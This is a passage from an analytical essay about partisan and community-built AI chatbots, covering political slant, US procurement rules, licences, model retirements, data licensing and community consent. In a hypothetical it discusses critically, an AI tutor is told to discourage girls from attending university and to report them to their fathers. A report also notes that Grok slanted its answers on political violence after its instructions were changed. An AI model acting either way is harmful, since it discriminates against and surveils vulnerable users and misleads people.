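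Other instructions are harder to classify. Arya had to say "illegal aliens" instead of "undocumented immigrants". Both terms refer to the same people, so the choice expresses a judgement without making a factual claim. The instruction to be "against vaccines" could mean opposing compulsory vaccination, which is a political position, or believing that vaccines don't work, which is wrong. A chatbot that follows this instruction will probably mix the two. Climate policy also combines facts and values, since physics can establish that carbon emissions cause warming, but how much to give up to cut them is partly a value judgement.

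Choosing which facts to count causes the most trouble. In June 2025, according to The New York Times, Grok told a user that right-wing political violence in the United States had been deadlier than left-wing violence, which matched several studies. After Musk objected and xAI changed the instructions, Grok said that the left was associated with more violent incidents, and it mentioned protests and riots. Deaths and incidents are different measures, and the number of incidents depends on whether riots are counted as political violence. An answer can mislead through its choice of measure even if every figure is correct. *Right-Wing Chatbots Turbocharge America’s Political and Cultural Wars* (Myers and Thompson, 2025) describes a related pattern in Arya and another chatbot, Enoch, which called protests political violence while playing down the actions of violent right-wing groups.

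A group that builds a political chatbot could test its factual answers separately from its opinions. It would check answers about dates, deaths and election results against the best evidence, whatever the group's politics, and have its own members judge the opinions. For questions that involve both, such as those about political violence, it could require the chatbot to say what it is counting.

### Do slanted chatbots change people's minds?

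Fisher and colleagues tested whether a chatbot's political slant influences its users in *Biased AI can Influence Political Decision-Making* (2024). They recruited 299 Americans, about half Democrats and half Republicans, and assigned each to a liberal, conservative or neutral chatbot without revealing its slant. In one experiment, participants gave their opinions on political topics that most of them didn't know well, talked to the chatbot, and gave their opinions again. In the other, they divided a city's budget among services such as education and public safety, and could change the division after talking to the chatbot.

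Compared with the neutral chatbot, both slanted chatbots moved participants towards the chatbot's side, even those from the opposing party. People who said they knew more about AI moved somewhat less, but the relationship was weak, and the researchers didn't test whether teaching people about AI reduced the effect.

The study's design makes influence easier to detect than it might be in ordinary life. People change their minds more readily about a zoning law they have just heard of than about abortion. The researchers also measured opinions right after the conversation, so the change may have faded within days. And they hid the chatbot's slant, whereas someone who opens Arya presumably knows Gab's politics.

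Studies published in *Nature* and *Science* in December 2025 also found that short conversations with chatbots could shift political opinions. Myers and Rosenbluth report in *Chatbots can meaningfully shift political opinions, studies find* that a brief conversation in one study was about four times as persuasive as a traditional television advertisement. Political advertisements usually move few voters, so the effect on any one person may still be small, but small changes can decide a close election. The chatbots in these studies were set up to persuade, so a general assistant with a mild political lean would probably have less effect in a single conversation, though it has far more conversations.

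None of these experiments addresses Rozado's main worry, that partisan chatbots will attract people who already agree with them. Fisher and colleagues assigned participants at random, which is the right way to find out whether a chatbot changes opinions, but real users choose their own. A conservative who moves from ChatGPT to Arya may vote the same way as before and still become more certain, or stop hearing good arguments from the other side. Andrew Hall, who worked on the Stanford and Dartmouth ratings, raises the same question in a Stanford Graduate School of Business article about assistants that people choose for their shared values. To test it, researchers would need to spend months following people who chose a partisan chatbot and similar people who stayed with a general one.

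### The executive order of July 2025

The American government has responded to the same complaint by demanding neutrality in the AI it buys. *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (White House, 2025), an order President Trump signed on 23 July 2025, tells federal agencies to buy only language models that follow two principles. "Truth-seeking" means that a model should prioritise historical accuracy, scientific inquiry and objectivity, and acknowledge uncertainty. "Ideological neutrality" means that it should be a nonpartisan tool, and that its developers shouldn't deliberately build in political judgements unless the user asks for them or can readily see them.

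The order covers federal purchasing and says that the government should be hesitant to regulate models in the private market. It therefore doesn't apply to a community's chatbot unless an agency wants to buy the chatbot. The order's indirect effect could be larger, because a company that adjusts a model to keep federal customers may sell the same model to everyone else, including communities that build on it.

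The first principle resembles Rozado's rule about facts. The second is less even-handed than its name suggests. Brookings' *Is the Politicization of Generative AI Inevitable* points out that the order's list of ideological biases includes "unconscious bias" and "systemic racism". But researchers can measure whether employers treat identical job applications differently by race. A model that reported such findings accurately would satisfy the first principle and might appear to break the second.

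On 11 December 2025, the Office of Management and Budget's memo *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025) gave agencies until 11 March 2026 to add both principles to their purchasing policies and set up a way for staff to report outputs that break them. Government Executive (2025) reported that the memo also asks agencies to change existing contracts. Vendors must supply at least their acceptable use rules, a description of the model or its data, guidance for users and a way to send feedback, according to GovWin's *White House Expands Stance on Federal AI Regulation*. The memo expires after two years unless the office extends it. In May 2026 the Department of Energy (2026) told its purchasing staff to put the principles into all new solicitations and orders for language models.

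These are mostly demands for paperwork. Hickok (2026), in *White House Takes Aim at Biased AI in Government, Leaves Key Gaps*, objects that vendors may evaluate themselves and that existing contracts get little scrutiny. Grok's treatment suggests that the order didn't impose a strict test at first. In September 2025, two months after Grok praised Hitler and Musk promised to fix an answer he disliked, the government's purchasing agency offered Grok to every federal agency for 42 cents each. That deal came before the detailed instructions, so it is weak evidence of how agencies apply them now.

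The Brennan Center, a legal institute, warned in August 2025 that a standard this vague would work as a threat, because companies would overcomply to be safe. The New Republic believes this has happened, but one of its main examples predates the order, so it doesn't support a claim about the order's effects. In April 2025, three months before Trump signed the order, Meta advertised that its Llama 4 model leaned politically no more than Grok. Meta may have been responding to earlier political pressure or to customers.

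In July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission, which polices unfair business practices, took the idea beyond purchasing by proposing a policy under which a company that steers its chatbot towards "undisclosed ideological objectives" may be deceiving consumers. Arya would probably be safer under such a rule than a general chatbot whose maker promises neutrality, because Gab advertises it as right-wing, though that disclosure would not correct its false statements about history. In December 2026 Vice President JD Vance asked Congress to legislate as well, arguing that AI companies, with the possible exception of Elon Musk's, would otherwise embed their own worldview in every answer.

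## What platform rules, licences and laws still decide

Gab can legally run a chatbot with almost any politics in the United States, but it still depends on other companies to reach users and take payments. Google removed Gab's app from its store in 2017, and PayPal closed its account in 2018 after a Gab user murdered 11 people at a synagogue in Pittsburgh. Most community projects are much less provocative than Gab, but they need the same kinds of suppliers.

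Suppose a people of 300,000 share a language and live on both sides of a border in East Africa, and their health association wants an assistant that answers questions about pregnancy and childhood illness in that language. The association wants it to use the indirect words that women there use for their bodies and to follow the national treatment guidelines. It can decide all this at a meeting, but it then needs permission from several outsiders, most of whom have never heard of the language.

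### From the model to the user's phone

If the association rents a model, it must first comply with the provider's usage policy. OpenAI's policies of October 2025 forbid tailored medical advice unless a licensed professional is appropriately involved. Anthropic's more exact policy of September 2025 requires a qualified professional to review medical guidance before it goes out to the public, and users must know that AI helped write it. CataractBot would meet this standard if doctors review every message, as Dennison and colleagues describe, but a bot that answers mothers instantly might not. The association might trust an experienced birth attendant more than a young doctor from the capital, but her review may not satisfy either policy if she has no licence.

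Providers' terms also cover training. A customer who fine-tunes a hosted model can use the result but can't take the files elsewhere. The large providers forbid customers from using a model's answers to develop a competing model. It is arguable whether a small health model in a minority language competes with ChatGPT, so a community that wants a commercial model to write its training examples, as Rozado did for his political chatbots, should check the terms first.

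Open-weight models come with licences that vary a good deal. OpenAI released its gpt-oss models in August 2025 under Apache 2.0, a standard software licence that lets anyone use, alter and sell the material, and that can't be revoked from anyone who follows its terms. Meta's Llama 3 licence of April 2024 has more conditions. Anyone who publishes an altered version must start its name with "Llama 3", and the attached policy forbids the unlicensed practice of medicine. Meta's Llama 4 licence of April 2025 excludes people living in the European Union and companies based there, though they may use products that others build with the model. A Breton or Sámi association in the EU therefore can't adapt Llama 4 for itself, even for harmless purposes.

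The association will probably download the model from a hosting site, and may publish its own version there. The site also has content rules. In 2022 Hugging Face, the largest such site, disabled downloads of GPT-4chan, a model a YouTuber had trained on posts from an extremist message board. People who already had a copy could keep using it.

Apple expects App Store apps in regulated fields such as healthcare to come from an organisation that provides the service, not from an individual developer, so a volunteer couldn't easily submit the app in her own name. Google Play requires apps that generate content with AI to let users report offensive output. Running the assistant on a messaging service avoids the app stores, but messaging services have their own rules. Since January 2026, Meta's terms for WhatsApp's business service have barred companies whose main product is a general-purpose AI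 assistant, a rule that European competition authorities have challenged. A clinic can still use AI to answer its patients, and the association's health line would probably be allowed too, but an assistant that answered any question in the language might not be.

If the association charges for the service or collects donations online, it also needs a payment company, which can influence what content the service allows. In April 2025, Civitai, a site where people share altered image models, banned several kinds of extreme sexual content to satisfy its payment partners. Its card processor still dropped it in May because the site allowed AI-generated pornography, and Civitai had to look for other ways to take money, including cryptocurrency. The content was largely legal, and no court or regulator had ordered the cutoff.

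The pressure on Civitai did some good. The site also banned models of real people that May, citing payment companies as well as new laws, and some users had been making such models to produce sexual images of women without their consent. But a payment processor has to satisfy its banks and card networks, and has no duty to hear the people its decisions affect. A health association is a much less likely target, and it can mostly avoid payment companies' rules by not charging its users.

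The law applies whichever supplier the association chooses. It may restrict what the assistant can tell people, as India's ban on revealing an unborn baby's sex did for ASHABot. Data protection law also usually has stricter rules for medical information. Our imagined people live in two countries, so their association has to comply with the laws of both.

Funders can also set conditions. *An experiment in equitable data licensing* (Tarkowski, 2026) reports that funders of African language data typically require its makers to release it under CC0, a legal tool that gives up all rights in the material. A community that accepts such a grant gives up control of its data before it trains a model.

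### When a provider withdraws a model

On 28 August 2026 OpenAI announced that it would stop supplying its models to Cursor, a popular tool for writing software. Elon Musk's company SpaceX had just bought Cursor for $60 billion. OpenAI's *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* explains that the contract allowed OpenAI to cancel within a limited time after a change of owner. OpenAI said it couldn't trust SpaceX to keep to its terms because Musk's companies had broken contracts before. It didn't accuse Cursor of misusing the models. It proposed to end access on 12 November, giving the longest notice the contract provided, and to withhold new models until then.

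The cutoff didn't happen. OpenAI temporarily extended access past 12 November, and on 2 December the two companies announced a new agreement with stronger protections on how SpaceX may use the models and their output. The agreement also gives Cursor, by then renamed Grok Build, access to the newest models, as *OpenAI reverses plan to cut SpaceX-owned Grok Build access to its models* (2026) reports.

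This outcome is only mildly reassuring for a small customer. Cursor was never in much danger. International Business Times' *OpenAI to End Cursor Access to Its AI Models* reports that Cursor's chief executive put OpenAI's share of its users' traffic at about 5%. Those users could also have reached OpenAI's models through their own accounts or a cloud company. Cursor had a custom contract, almost four years of dealings with OpenAI, and a very rich owner. A health association would have only the provider's standard terms and a support email address. When OpenAI objected to the stories in AI Dungeon, Latitude hurriedly wrote a filter because it feared a shutdown.

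A community is much more likely to lose its model because the provider retires it. OpenAI gave six months' notice that it would shut down GPT-5, GPT-5 mini and o3 for API customers on 11 December 2026. Fine-tuned versions stop working on the same day, according to TecAdmin's *GPT-5, GPT-5 mini and o3 Shutdown on 11 Dec 2026* (2026). The association would keep its training examples, but it would have to pay to fine-tune another model, if the provider offered fine-tuning for it, and repeat its tests.

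The replacement may also cost more. Suppose the assistant gets 1,000 questions a day, and each uses 3,000 tokens of instructions and retrieved text and 300 tokens of answer. At the prices TecAdmin lists, this costs $1.35 a day on GPT-5 mini and $4.50 on GPT-6.1 Terra, the replacement OpenAI recommends. GPT-6 Luna would cost 45 cents a day, but the association would first have to check whether it handles the language well enough.

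Google's method is easier for programmers but riskier for a health service. TecAdmin's *AI Model Retirements 2026–2027* (2026) reports that Google planned to start automatically sending requests for two Gemini 2.5 models to newer ones on 1 December 2026. The assistant would keep running, so people might not notice that a different model was answering, perhaps with blunter words for the body than the ones the association chose.

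The same calendar lists whisper-1, OpenAI's hosted version of its Whisper speech recogniser, for retirement on 26 February 2027. OpenAI also published Whisper's files, so anyone who has downloaded them can keep running the model.

Open-weight models still carry political risk. Many of the best are Chinese, and in November 2026 two committees of the US House of Representatives recommended banning models developed in China from federal systems and from work under federal contracts. Cursor, which had built one of its models on a Chinese one, told the committees it would look into phasing out Chinese models, according to UA.News' *Coding platform Cursor considers phasing out Chinese AI models*. If the government adopted the ban, an American charity with a federal contract might have to drop a Chinese model from that work even though the licence allowed it.

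### When altering a model brings duties under the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act puts duties on the "provider" of a general-purpose AI model, usually the company that trained it. The provider must document the model, have a policy for complying with copyright law, and publish a summary of the training data. Someone who alters another company's model can become a provider too, with duties limited to the alteration.

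As a rule of thumb, the European Commission's guidelines of July 2025 treat someone who alters a model as a provider if the alteration takes more than a third of the computing used to train the original. If that person can't find out how much computing the original took, the threshold is a third of 10²³ operations, or a third of 10²⁵ if the original is one of the very large models that the EU's AI Act treats as a systemic risk.

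A small project will come nowhere near this. The computing needed to train a model is roughly

6 × number of parameters × number of training tokens.

If the association fine-tunes all of Llama 3 8B, the number of parameters stays the same, so it only has to compare tokens. Meta trained the model on about 15 trillion tokens, so the limit of one third is about 5 trillion. A million question-and-answer pairs of 500 tokens each would total half a billion tokens, or one ten-thousandth of the limit. Even the far longer training that NovelAI planned for its Llama model was about 3% of the original training.

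When a community trains a model from scratch, however, it is the only possible provider. The guidelines generally count a model as general-purpose if it can generate text, speech, images or video and took more than 10²³ operations to train. A model with 3 billion parameters, the size of Longbeard's Ephrem, would reach that threshold after training on about 5.6 trillion tokens, far more text than most minority languages have. A model that only transcribes speech, like Te Hiku's, falls outside the definition because that task is too narrow.

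These duties also apply only to models put on the EU market, so an association that serves only East Africa can ignore them. For a small association that offers a health assistant to speakers in Europe, the Act's rules on what the assistant does matter much more than the computing threshold. The association must make sure that users know they are talking to a machine. If the assistant counts as a medical device that needs an outside assessment, the association also faces the much heavier duties for high-risk systems. An assistant that explains a vaccination schedule might avoid that category, but one that diagnoses a feverish child probably wouldn't.

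### Three routes to a health assistant

The association has three ways to get its assistant.

| | Rent a company's model | Adapt an open-weight model | Train its own |
|---|---|---|---|
| What is forbidden | Whatever the provider's policy bans, including medical advice without a professional | Whatever the licence bans; Apache 2.0 adds no limits on use | Whatever the law and the licences on its data ban |
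| What others can withdraw | The model and any fine-tuned version of it | Hosting, app and payment services, but not the association's copy | Hosting, app and payment services |
| Who is liable for harm | Mainly the association | The association | The association |
| What is lost in quality | Least, though the model may be weak in the language | Some with the largest models, more with small ones | Most |

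Liability differs less between the routes than one might expect. If the assistant gives a mother the wrong dose for her child, she will complain to the association, whose name is on the service. Model companies typically cap what they owe a customer in their standard terms, and open-weight licences normally supply the model "as is", with no promise that it works. The association could try to recover some of its loss from a company whose model was defective, but it would be suing under terms the company wrote. A new EU directive makes European law stricter by treating software as a product and holding its maker liable for injuries caused by defects, for products put on the market after 9 December 2026. It exempts free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity, which may protect a volunteer who publishes a model but not a company that sells a service built on it.

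The best open-weight models are now fairly close in quality to the best closed ones. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, estimated in May 2026 that open models trail closed ones by about four months. That gap matters little to a health association, which will spend longer than that collecting documents and persuading nurses to help. However, the estimate is of general ability, and doesn't show how well either kind of model handles a language with 300,000 speakers. An association that wants to run the model on an office computer also has to accept one weaker than the best open models.

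Training a language model from scratch gives a community the most freedom but produces the worst assistant. Commercial models overtook the PROMPTS team's own model even in Swahili, which has far more text than our imagined language. A weak model is a more serious problem in a health service, where it can hurt someone, than in a storytelling game. It makes more sense for the association to train a single-purpose model. A speech recogniser for its own language would probably help most, since many callers will prefer to talk.

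For the assistant itself, I would rent first—or rather, the association should rent first, if it prepares to leave.

An association that rents a model should keep its documents, glossary and test questions in its own files, and regularly run the same tests on a downloaded open-weight model. If the provider then retires the rented model or objects to the association's service, the association can switch within days to a model that is worse but already tested. For groups whose callers would be in danger if anyone read their questions, privacy may justify using a weaker model from the start instead of renting.

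### Licences that communities write

A community that collects its own recordings or texts can set terms for how others use them. Te Hiku's Kaitiakitanga licence was an early example, and African researchers have since written two licences that are more specific about each party's obligations.

In *Addressing Inequitable Openness in Licences for Sharing African Data and Datasets*, Okorie and Omino (2025) share Te Hiku's objection to ordinary open licences, that giving everyone the same permission doesn't benefit everyone equally. Creative Commons, which publishes the most widely used open licences, has reported similar concerns from people who work with African language data.

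Okorie, Omino and their colleagues wrote the Nwulite Obodo Open Data License in 2024. Everyone who uses the data must credit its makers and share adapted versions on the same terms. Users in developing countries, meaning any country that the World Bank doesn't class as high-income, have no further obligations. Users elsewhere must first provide a benefit that the dataset's owner has named, which can be money, access to computers, training or a part in developing the system. The licence doesn't forbid commercial use.

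Tarkowski found one dataset under this licence by April 2026, a collection of speech in Dholuo, a Kenyan language with about 5 million speakers. People who helped create the dataset chose the licence in workshops. The workshops took much longer than ticking a box on a website, but they meant people knew what they were agreeing to. Okorie had found that many people in the field used open licences without fully understanding them.

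The Esethu licence, from the South African company Lelapa AI and its partners, combines a standard non-commercial licence for research with a separate agreement for businesses (Rajab, Aremu and colleagues, 2025, *The Esethu Framework*). Only non-African businesses pay a fee, though African ones still have to ask for permission. A business counts as African if it is registered and headquartered in an African country, or if its largest shareholding is African.

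| | Nwulite Obodo | Esethu |
|---|---|---|
| Non-commercial research | Free in developing countries; a benefit owed elsewhere | Free everywhere |
| African business | Free, unless its country is high-income | Free on request |
| American business | Owes a benefit that the owner names | Pays a fee |
| Chinese business | Free, as of April 2026 | Pays a fee |
| Where the proceeds go | The owner decides | More data in African languages |

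China's place in the table is the oddest result of the Nwulite Obodo terms. The licence is meant to stop powerful companies from taking African data and giving nothing back, yet it lets Chinese companies that are among the world's largest AI developers use the data free, while a Kenyan doctoral student at a British university may have to negotiate. Lelapa AI argued during the consultation for separating Africa from everywhere else, and its own licence does so. Under that licence, Chinese developers don't get free use, but a small business in Bolivia pays the same as one in California unless Lelapa AI agrees to a discount.

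Esethu's first dataset is 10 hours of isiXhosa, a South African language, read aloud by eight paid speakers. Training on it reduced an existing speech recogniser's word error rate from 35.6% to 31.0%, though the test used only two speakers and 40 minutes of audio. The agreement requires the partners to spend all commercial proceeds on new data, so speakers benefit mainly through paid work and, eventually, better tools.

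Rajab and colleagues project that this reinvestment could expand the dataset from 10 hours to 893 in a year, but their assumptions don't support that. They start with monthly income of 1% of what the dataset cost to make, enough for about six minutes of new speech, and assume it grows by 20% a quarter. At a constant cost per hour, that buys a little over an hour and a half of speech in the first year. Reaching 893 hours would take about 550 customers, each paying at that rate. The rule about spending the proceeds is still a good one, but the forecast is not a sound basis for planning jobs.

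The researchers' own test also shows how one licence can restrict what another allows. They further trained Meta's MMS recogniser, whose licence covers non-commercial use only. An African start-up can get the isiXhosa recordings free for its business, but it would need Meta's permission to sell a service built on the improved recogniser. Otherwise, it would have to train a different model.

### Are these licences open, and can anyone enforce them?

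Supporters of open data objected that the Nwulite Obodo licence would enclose a shared resource. Tarkowski rejects this criticism because anyone can get the data and the licence keeps the usual rules on credit and sharing. His report deserves some caution, since the Mozilla Foundation commissioned it and Mozilla projects supported the licence's development. The critics are right on the narrow question of definition, because an open licence in the established sense gives everyone the same permission. GODAN Action, a training programme on open data, lists crediting the source and sharing under the same terms as the acceptable conditions. A licence that places more conditions on a user in Berlin than on one in Lagos goes beyond these.

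The definition doesn't settle whether the terms are fair, though. The alternative to a restricted licence may be no release, which would give researchers even less. Rajab and colleagues mention a team that collected more than 5,000 sentences in Oshindonga, a dialect spoken in Namibia and Angola, but didn't publish them because no licence would have benefited the people who made them.

Negotiating benefits with each data owner makes it harder to combine datasets. A developer who wants to combine recordings in 40 African languages can do so quickly if they are all under the same open licence. If each owner asks for a different benefit in return, the developer has to negotiate 40 agreements and will probably leave out the smallest languages. Tarkowski sees the contact as an advantage because it makes the community visible to whoever uses its data, but this only holds when a company wants the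 data enough to get in touch. Owners could reduce the negotiating by publishing a few standard benefits in advance, such as a fixed fee or a set number of computing hours.

Enforcement is the bigger weakness. As Okorie and Omino explain, a licence is permission to do something otherwise unlawful. It therefore has force only where the owner has a legal right to withhold permission. Copyright may protect a collection of recordings, but it doesn't always prevent training. In June 2025 two American judges ruled on the facts of their cases that training language models on copyrighted books was fair use. If a court took the same view of a speech dataset, a company that had obtained the files without agreeing to any terms could argue that it didn't need the licence and owed nothing under it.

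A contract gives the owner a firmer claim, because a company that accepts the terms to download the data has promised to follow them, whatever copyright law allows. Owners should therefore keep the files behind a registration page and record who agrees to which terms. They still have to discover a breach, which is difficult when the only evidence is that a company's speech recogniser has become unexpectedly good at Dholuo. They then have to pay for a lawsuit, possibly in another country. Tarkowski concludes that such a licence needs a trusted institution to manage access on the community's behalf.

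Large companies with reputations to protect may comply with the terms without a lawsuit, and a university or public funder can require its partners to comply. A developer who doesn't care about its reputation or these partnerships can probably ignore the terms. OpenAI had lawyers, a custom contract and control of the running model. When it decided that it couldn't rely on SpaceX's promises, it threatened to switch the model off. The owners of the Dholuo recordings can refuse new downloads, but they can't disable the copies that people already have.

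## Who speaks for a community and what it may impose on its members

Nearly all Dholuo speakers were absent from the workshops that chose a licence for recordings of their language. Their absence may not matter much for a speech dataset, but it matters more when someone builds an assistant on "our values", because the builder is assuming that there is a "we" and that it has already settled what it values. The Catholic Church has an office for settling such questions, though Catholics still argue about women deacons. Most communities have no such office, and some of their members have far more influence than others over what the group is supposed to believe.

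Anyone who builds an AI assistant around a community's values has to find out what its members want, and then decide how much those who disagree must accept.

### The Eastern Band Cherokee survey

Cherokee One Feather's *Respect our language. Respect our elders* (2021) reported 188 fluent Cherokee speakers in the Eastern Band of Cherokee Indians, a North Carolina tribe of about 16,000. An AI tutor might seem useful to learners who have so few people to practise with.

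Most of the 91 people who answered a survey at the tribe's Kituwah Celebration on 6 June 2026 opposed using generative AI to teach Cherokee. *Should AI be used with the Cherokee language?* (Davin, Dornburg and Francis, 2026) reports that opposition outweighed support by four to one. The article doesn't give the counts, but if everyone took a side, about 73 people were opposed and 18 were in favor.

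The most common written objection was the environmental cost of data centres. Respondents also feared that AI would distort the language, and that outside companies would train AI on what Cherokee people typed and then charge them a subscription. One wrote that it was rude to use AI while human speakers exist. People of different ages, with and without experience of the technology, raised these worries. Some respondents saw benefits, such as help for people with communication impairments.

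Some of these objections depend on who runs the system. One respondent proposed that the tribe train its own model and keep it on its own small servers. This would resolve the complaint about ownership and probably much of the one about energy, but it wouldn't satisfy someone who thinks only people should pass on a language. The four-to-one result therefore doesn't measure support for a tribe-owned model, and the organisers would have to ask about that separately.

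The sample is also weak evidence of what the whole tribe thinks. The respondents, less than 0.6% of the tribe's membership, were people at a cultural celebration who chose to fill in a form. They included learners, elders and fluent speakers, but the article doesn't break the answers down by group. Even with a breakdown, it isn't obvious how to weigh the groups, because fluent speakers know best what a bad tutor would do to the language, but learners would be the ones using the tutor. Davin and colleagues write that the choices "belong to the community" and ask readers for more opinions.

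If the tribe decided against AI in its classrooms, it would be exercising autonomy as much as Te Hiku did by building a speech recogniser. Learners might get less practice as a result, but the tribe would bear that loss, which is a good reason for the tribe to make the decision.

The Cherokee Nation, a separate tribal government based in Oklahoma, has instead adopted an AI policy that sets up a committee to approve, limit or prohibit any proposed tool, according to Anadisgoi's *Cherokee Nation signs first AI policy, vows to protect language, culture*. Tribal Business News' *Cherokee Nation enacts AI policy to balance innovation with cultural protection* reports that one of the Nation's projects is a closed-source model for drafting communications and organising knowledge. The two tribes may not disagree, since this model is for office work rather than language teaching. But they share a language,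 and neither government can accept or refuse AI on behalf of everyone who speaks it.

They have even less control over other people. NewsChannel 5's *This Tennessee Tech professor is working to help preserve the Cherokee language* describes Jesse Roberts, a computer scientist who hopes AI can help keep Cherokee alive. A tribe can decline to use such a tool and withhold its own recordings, but it can't stop a researcher from working with material already public.

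### Inferring values from what people write

A developer could skip the survey and have a model work out a community's values from its members' writing. VASTU, a test by Goyal and colleagues, gives an idea of how well this works. The model has to tell high-scoring comments from lower-scoring ones in a set of 75,000 from 15 Reddit communities. Half the comments had scores (upvotes minus downvotes) in the top 5% for their community, and the other half came from below the 70th percentile.

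The best classifier scored 0.74, meaning it would rank the popular comment first only about three times in four. Prompted general models did worse. The real task is harder than the test, because Goyal and colleagues left out comments of middling popularity.

Reasoning at greater length didn't help. GPT-5-mini, the one reasoning model in the study, scored between 0.53 and 0.57. The researchers also read 150 of GPT-4o's mistakes. The model was applying its own standard for a good comment. It often marked down short, funny or sweary comments as low effort or unprofessional. In expert communities, it sometimes made the opposite mistake and approved comments that sounded authoritative but were wrong.

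Goyal and colleagues conclude that quality depends on the community and that each community may need its own small model. Their scores only weakly support this. The best classifier scored 0.74 when they trained a separate copy for each community and 0.73 when they trained one copy on all 15, so most of what it learned was evidently useful across all of them.

Vote scores also hide disagreement. A comment with 500 upvotes and 480 downvotes gets a score of 20, the same as one with 20 upvotes and no downvotes. The first split the community while the second mildly pleased a few people, but the scores a model is trained on don't distinguish them. Members who read without voting aren't counted. The researchers also removed deleted comments and everything by banned authors. This is a normal way to clean data, but a dissenter banned by the moderators then has no influence on what the model learns.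 Even a perfect result on VASTU would therefore show only that a model can predict what active voters rewarded in 2016 and 2017. A community that wants an assistant to follow its values has to ask its members, including those who don't vote.

Asking members about their values also takes care. *Whose Values, Which Contexts, and What Signals?* draws on responses from more than 700 people in China, Japan, South Korea and Singapore. Their answers to general questionnaires about values only weakly predicted which values they put first in a particular situation, such as a family dispute. Restricting the sample to some subgroups shifted the estimate of the culture's values. Language models playing the part of members gave less varied answers than the real people did and resembled some subgroups more than others. The researchers recommend asking people directly which value should take priority in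 a given case rather than inferring it from the answers they prefer, because someone may prefer an answer simply for being well written.

They also had to decide who counted as a member. They accepted people whose nationality, language, family background and other details together showed a lasting connection with the culture. This keeps out strangers, but it may also exclude people who have mixed backgrounds or have drifted away. Those people are probably more likely than others to question the culture's rules. The Eastern Band would face the same problem if it had to decide whether a learner from outside the tribe should have a say in a Cherokee tutor.

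### Protecting a group and restricting its members

Even good surveys would leave some members in the minority, and political philosophers have long argued about what a group may require of them. The Canadian philosopher Will Kymlicka defends special rights for minority cultures in *Liberalism, Community, and Culture* (1989) and *Multicultural Citizenship* (1995). In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's summary, his argument starts from individuals, who need a culture to give them a range of meaningful lives to choose from. Members of a minority have a harder time keeping their culture than the majority does, and special rights make up for that disadvantage.

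On this basis Kymlicka distinguishes external protections from internal restrictions. An external protection limits what the larger society can do to the group, for example by guaranteeing it schools in its own language. An internal restriction limits what the group's own members may do or question. He supports many external protections but generally opposes internal restrictions, because a group that stops its members from choosing defeats the purpose of protecting their culture. He argues that people should be free to "question and possibly revise the traditional practices of their community" (quoted in Okin 1998, *Feminism and Multiculturalism*).

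Suppose a religious minority runs the only secondary school that teaches in its language. Pupils must use the school's AI tutor for homework, and a council of elders writes the tutor's rules. The tutor teaches history from the community's own sources as well as the national textbook, and the software company has agreed not to change this without the council's consent. The council also tells the tutor to discourage girls from applying to universities in the city, and to report any girl who asks about them to her father.

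Kymlicka's distinction handles both rules well. The agreement with the company is an external protection, and the instruction about girls is an internal restriction.

Other rules are harder to classify. Having the tutor speak only the minority language helps protect that language from a much larger neighbour, but it gives pupils less practice in the language they would need for a job elsewhere. The council may not have intended that. Halley, in *Culture Constrains*, complains that defenders of cultural rights, including Kymlicka, describe how culture liberates people but leave out how it constrains them. The council should therefore look at how each rule affects pupils, whatever its purpose.

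In his later book, Kymlicka also makes an exception for indigenous peoples and other conquered nations, which he would not require to be internally liberal. Okin finds his reasons unconvincing. If Kymlicka is right, outsiders would have less standing to object to a restrictive Māori or Cherokee AI tutor, and any change would have to come from the members.

### Okin's objection on behalf of women

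Susan Moller Okin, a feminist political philosopher, accepted much of Kymlicka's standard but thought he applied it too narrowly. He would deny special rights to a group that openly kept women from voting or going to school. But much discrimination happens at home, where no law or public rule mentions it. For example, girls do more of the housework and learn to defer to men. Okin argued that virtually no culture, minority or majority, would pass Kymlicka's test if it covered the home. She also pointed out that cultural rules are largely about marriage, divorce, children and inheritance, so defending them usually affects women more than men. People also bring these subjects to personal AI assistants.

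The men who benefit from such customs often speak for the group as well. Okin writes, in a line quoted by the philosophy site Philosophie InDebate, that powerful men are usually placed to "determine and articulate the group's beliefs, practices, and interests". Men's voices can also dominate AI data, even when no rule favors them. Te Hiku's bilingual recordings, for instance, are mostly of men, who did most of the talking at community meetings.

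Suppose the school's council drops its instruction about universities after a complaint. The tutor may still suggest engineering to boys and nursing to girls, because the developers fine-tuned it on past advice from the school's teachers. The tutor's written rules would now pass Kymlicka's test, but Okin's objection gives the school a reason to look further, for example by sending the tutor the same questions under boys' and girls' names and comparing the answers. A vote on the rules might not reveal the problem, because even group-aware consensus doesn't protect girls whose votes are scattered among several opinion groups.

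In *Susan Okin Responds*, Okin asks for independent discussions with the women of any group whose spokesmen claim special rights, especially the young women. Older women have already built their lives around the group's rules and owe some of their standing to having followed them.

Homi Bhabha accused Okin of wanting to "divide and rule" by choosing which women to hear, and Bhikhu Parekh thought it "patronizing" to treat women who reject feminism as victims of indoctrination. Okin replied that she wanted to hear young women because they often disagree with one another, for instance about headscarves. Bhabha's charge would be fair if the software company picked three unhappy girls and called them the voice of the community, but it is much weaker if every pupil can answer in private.

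Bhabha argues in *Liberalism's Sacred Cow* that liberals who picture minorities as guardians of an unchanging tradition sound like the patriarchal elders. A developer can easily make the same mistake, because an assistant built from a community's oldest and most official texts will present that community as more uniform, and probably more conservative, than its living members are.

### Kukathas and the freedom to leave

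Chandran Kukathas, a liberal political theorist, would give groups more freedom. In *Are There Any Cultural Rights?* (1992), he argues that minority groups should get no special privileges but that the larger society should leave them alone, even if they treat their members illiberally. He doesn't think everyone has to value individual choice. In his view, a way of life is legitimate if the people in it are "prepared to acquiesce in it" (quoted by Okin). To protect members, he requires communities to let dissenters leave, as Parekh explains in *Varied Moral World*.

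This works well for an assistant that adults choose to use. A Catholic who dislikes Magisterium AI's answers can stop using it and remain a Catholic. This approach also avoids letting outsiders decide which customs are acceptable, a power they have often used badly, as when they pressured Māori to speak English. A tutor from the national education ministry would also reflect a particular set of values.

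But a 15-year-old girl at the minority school can't simply leave. To avoid the tutor she would have to change schools, giving up her friends and lessons in her own language, and her parents would have to agree. *Between Intra-Group Vulnerability and Inter-Group Vulnerability* (2022), a legal paper, warns that relying on a right of exit can add to members' financial and emotional distress. Okin returned to the problem in *Mistresses of Their Own Destiny* (2002), arguing for a realistic right of exit, meaning one that a member could actually use. Whether a member can use it depends a lot on education. Okin's earlier article discusses Ultra-Orthodox schools in Israel where boys learned almost no secular subjects beyond elementary arithmetic. Such an education prepares them badly for any other life.

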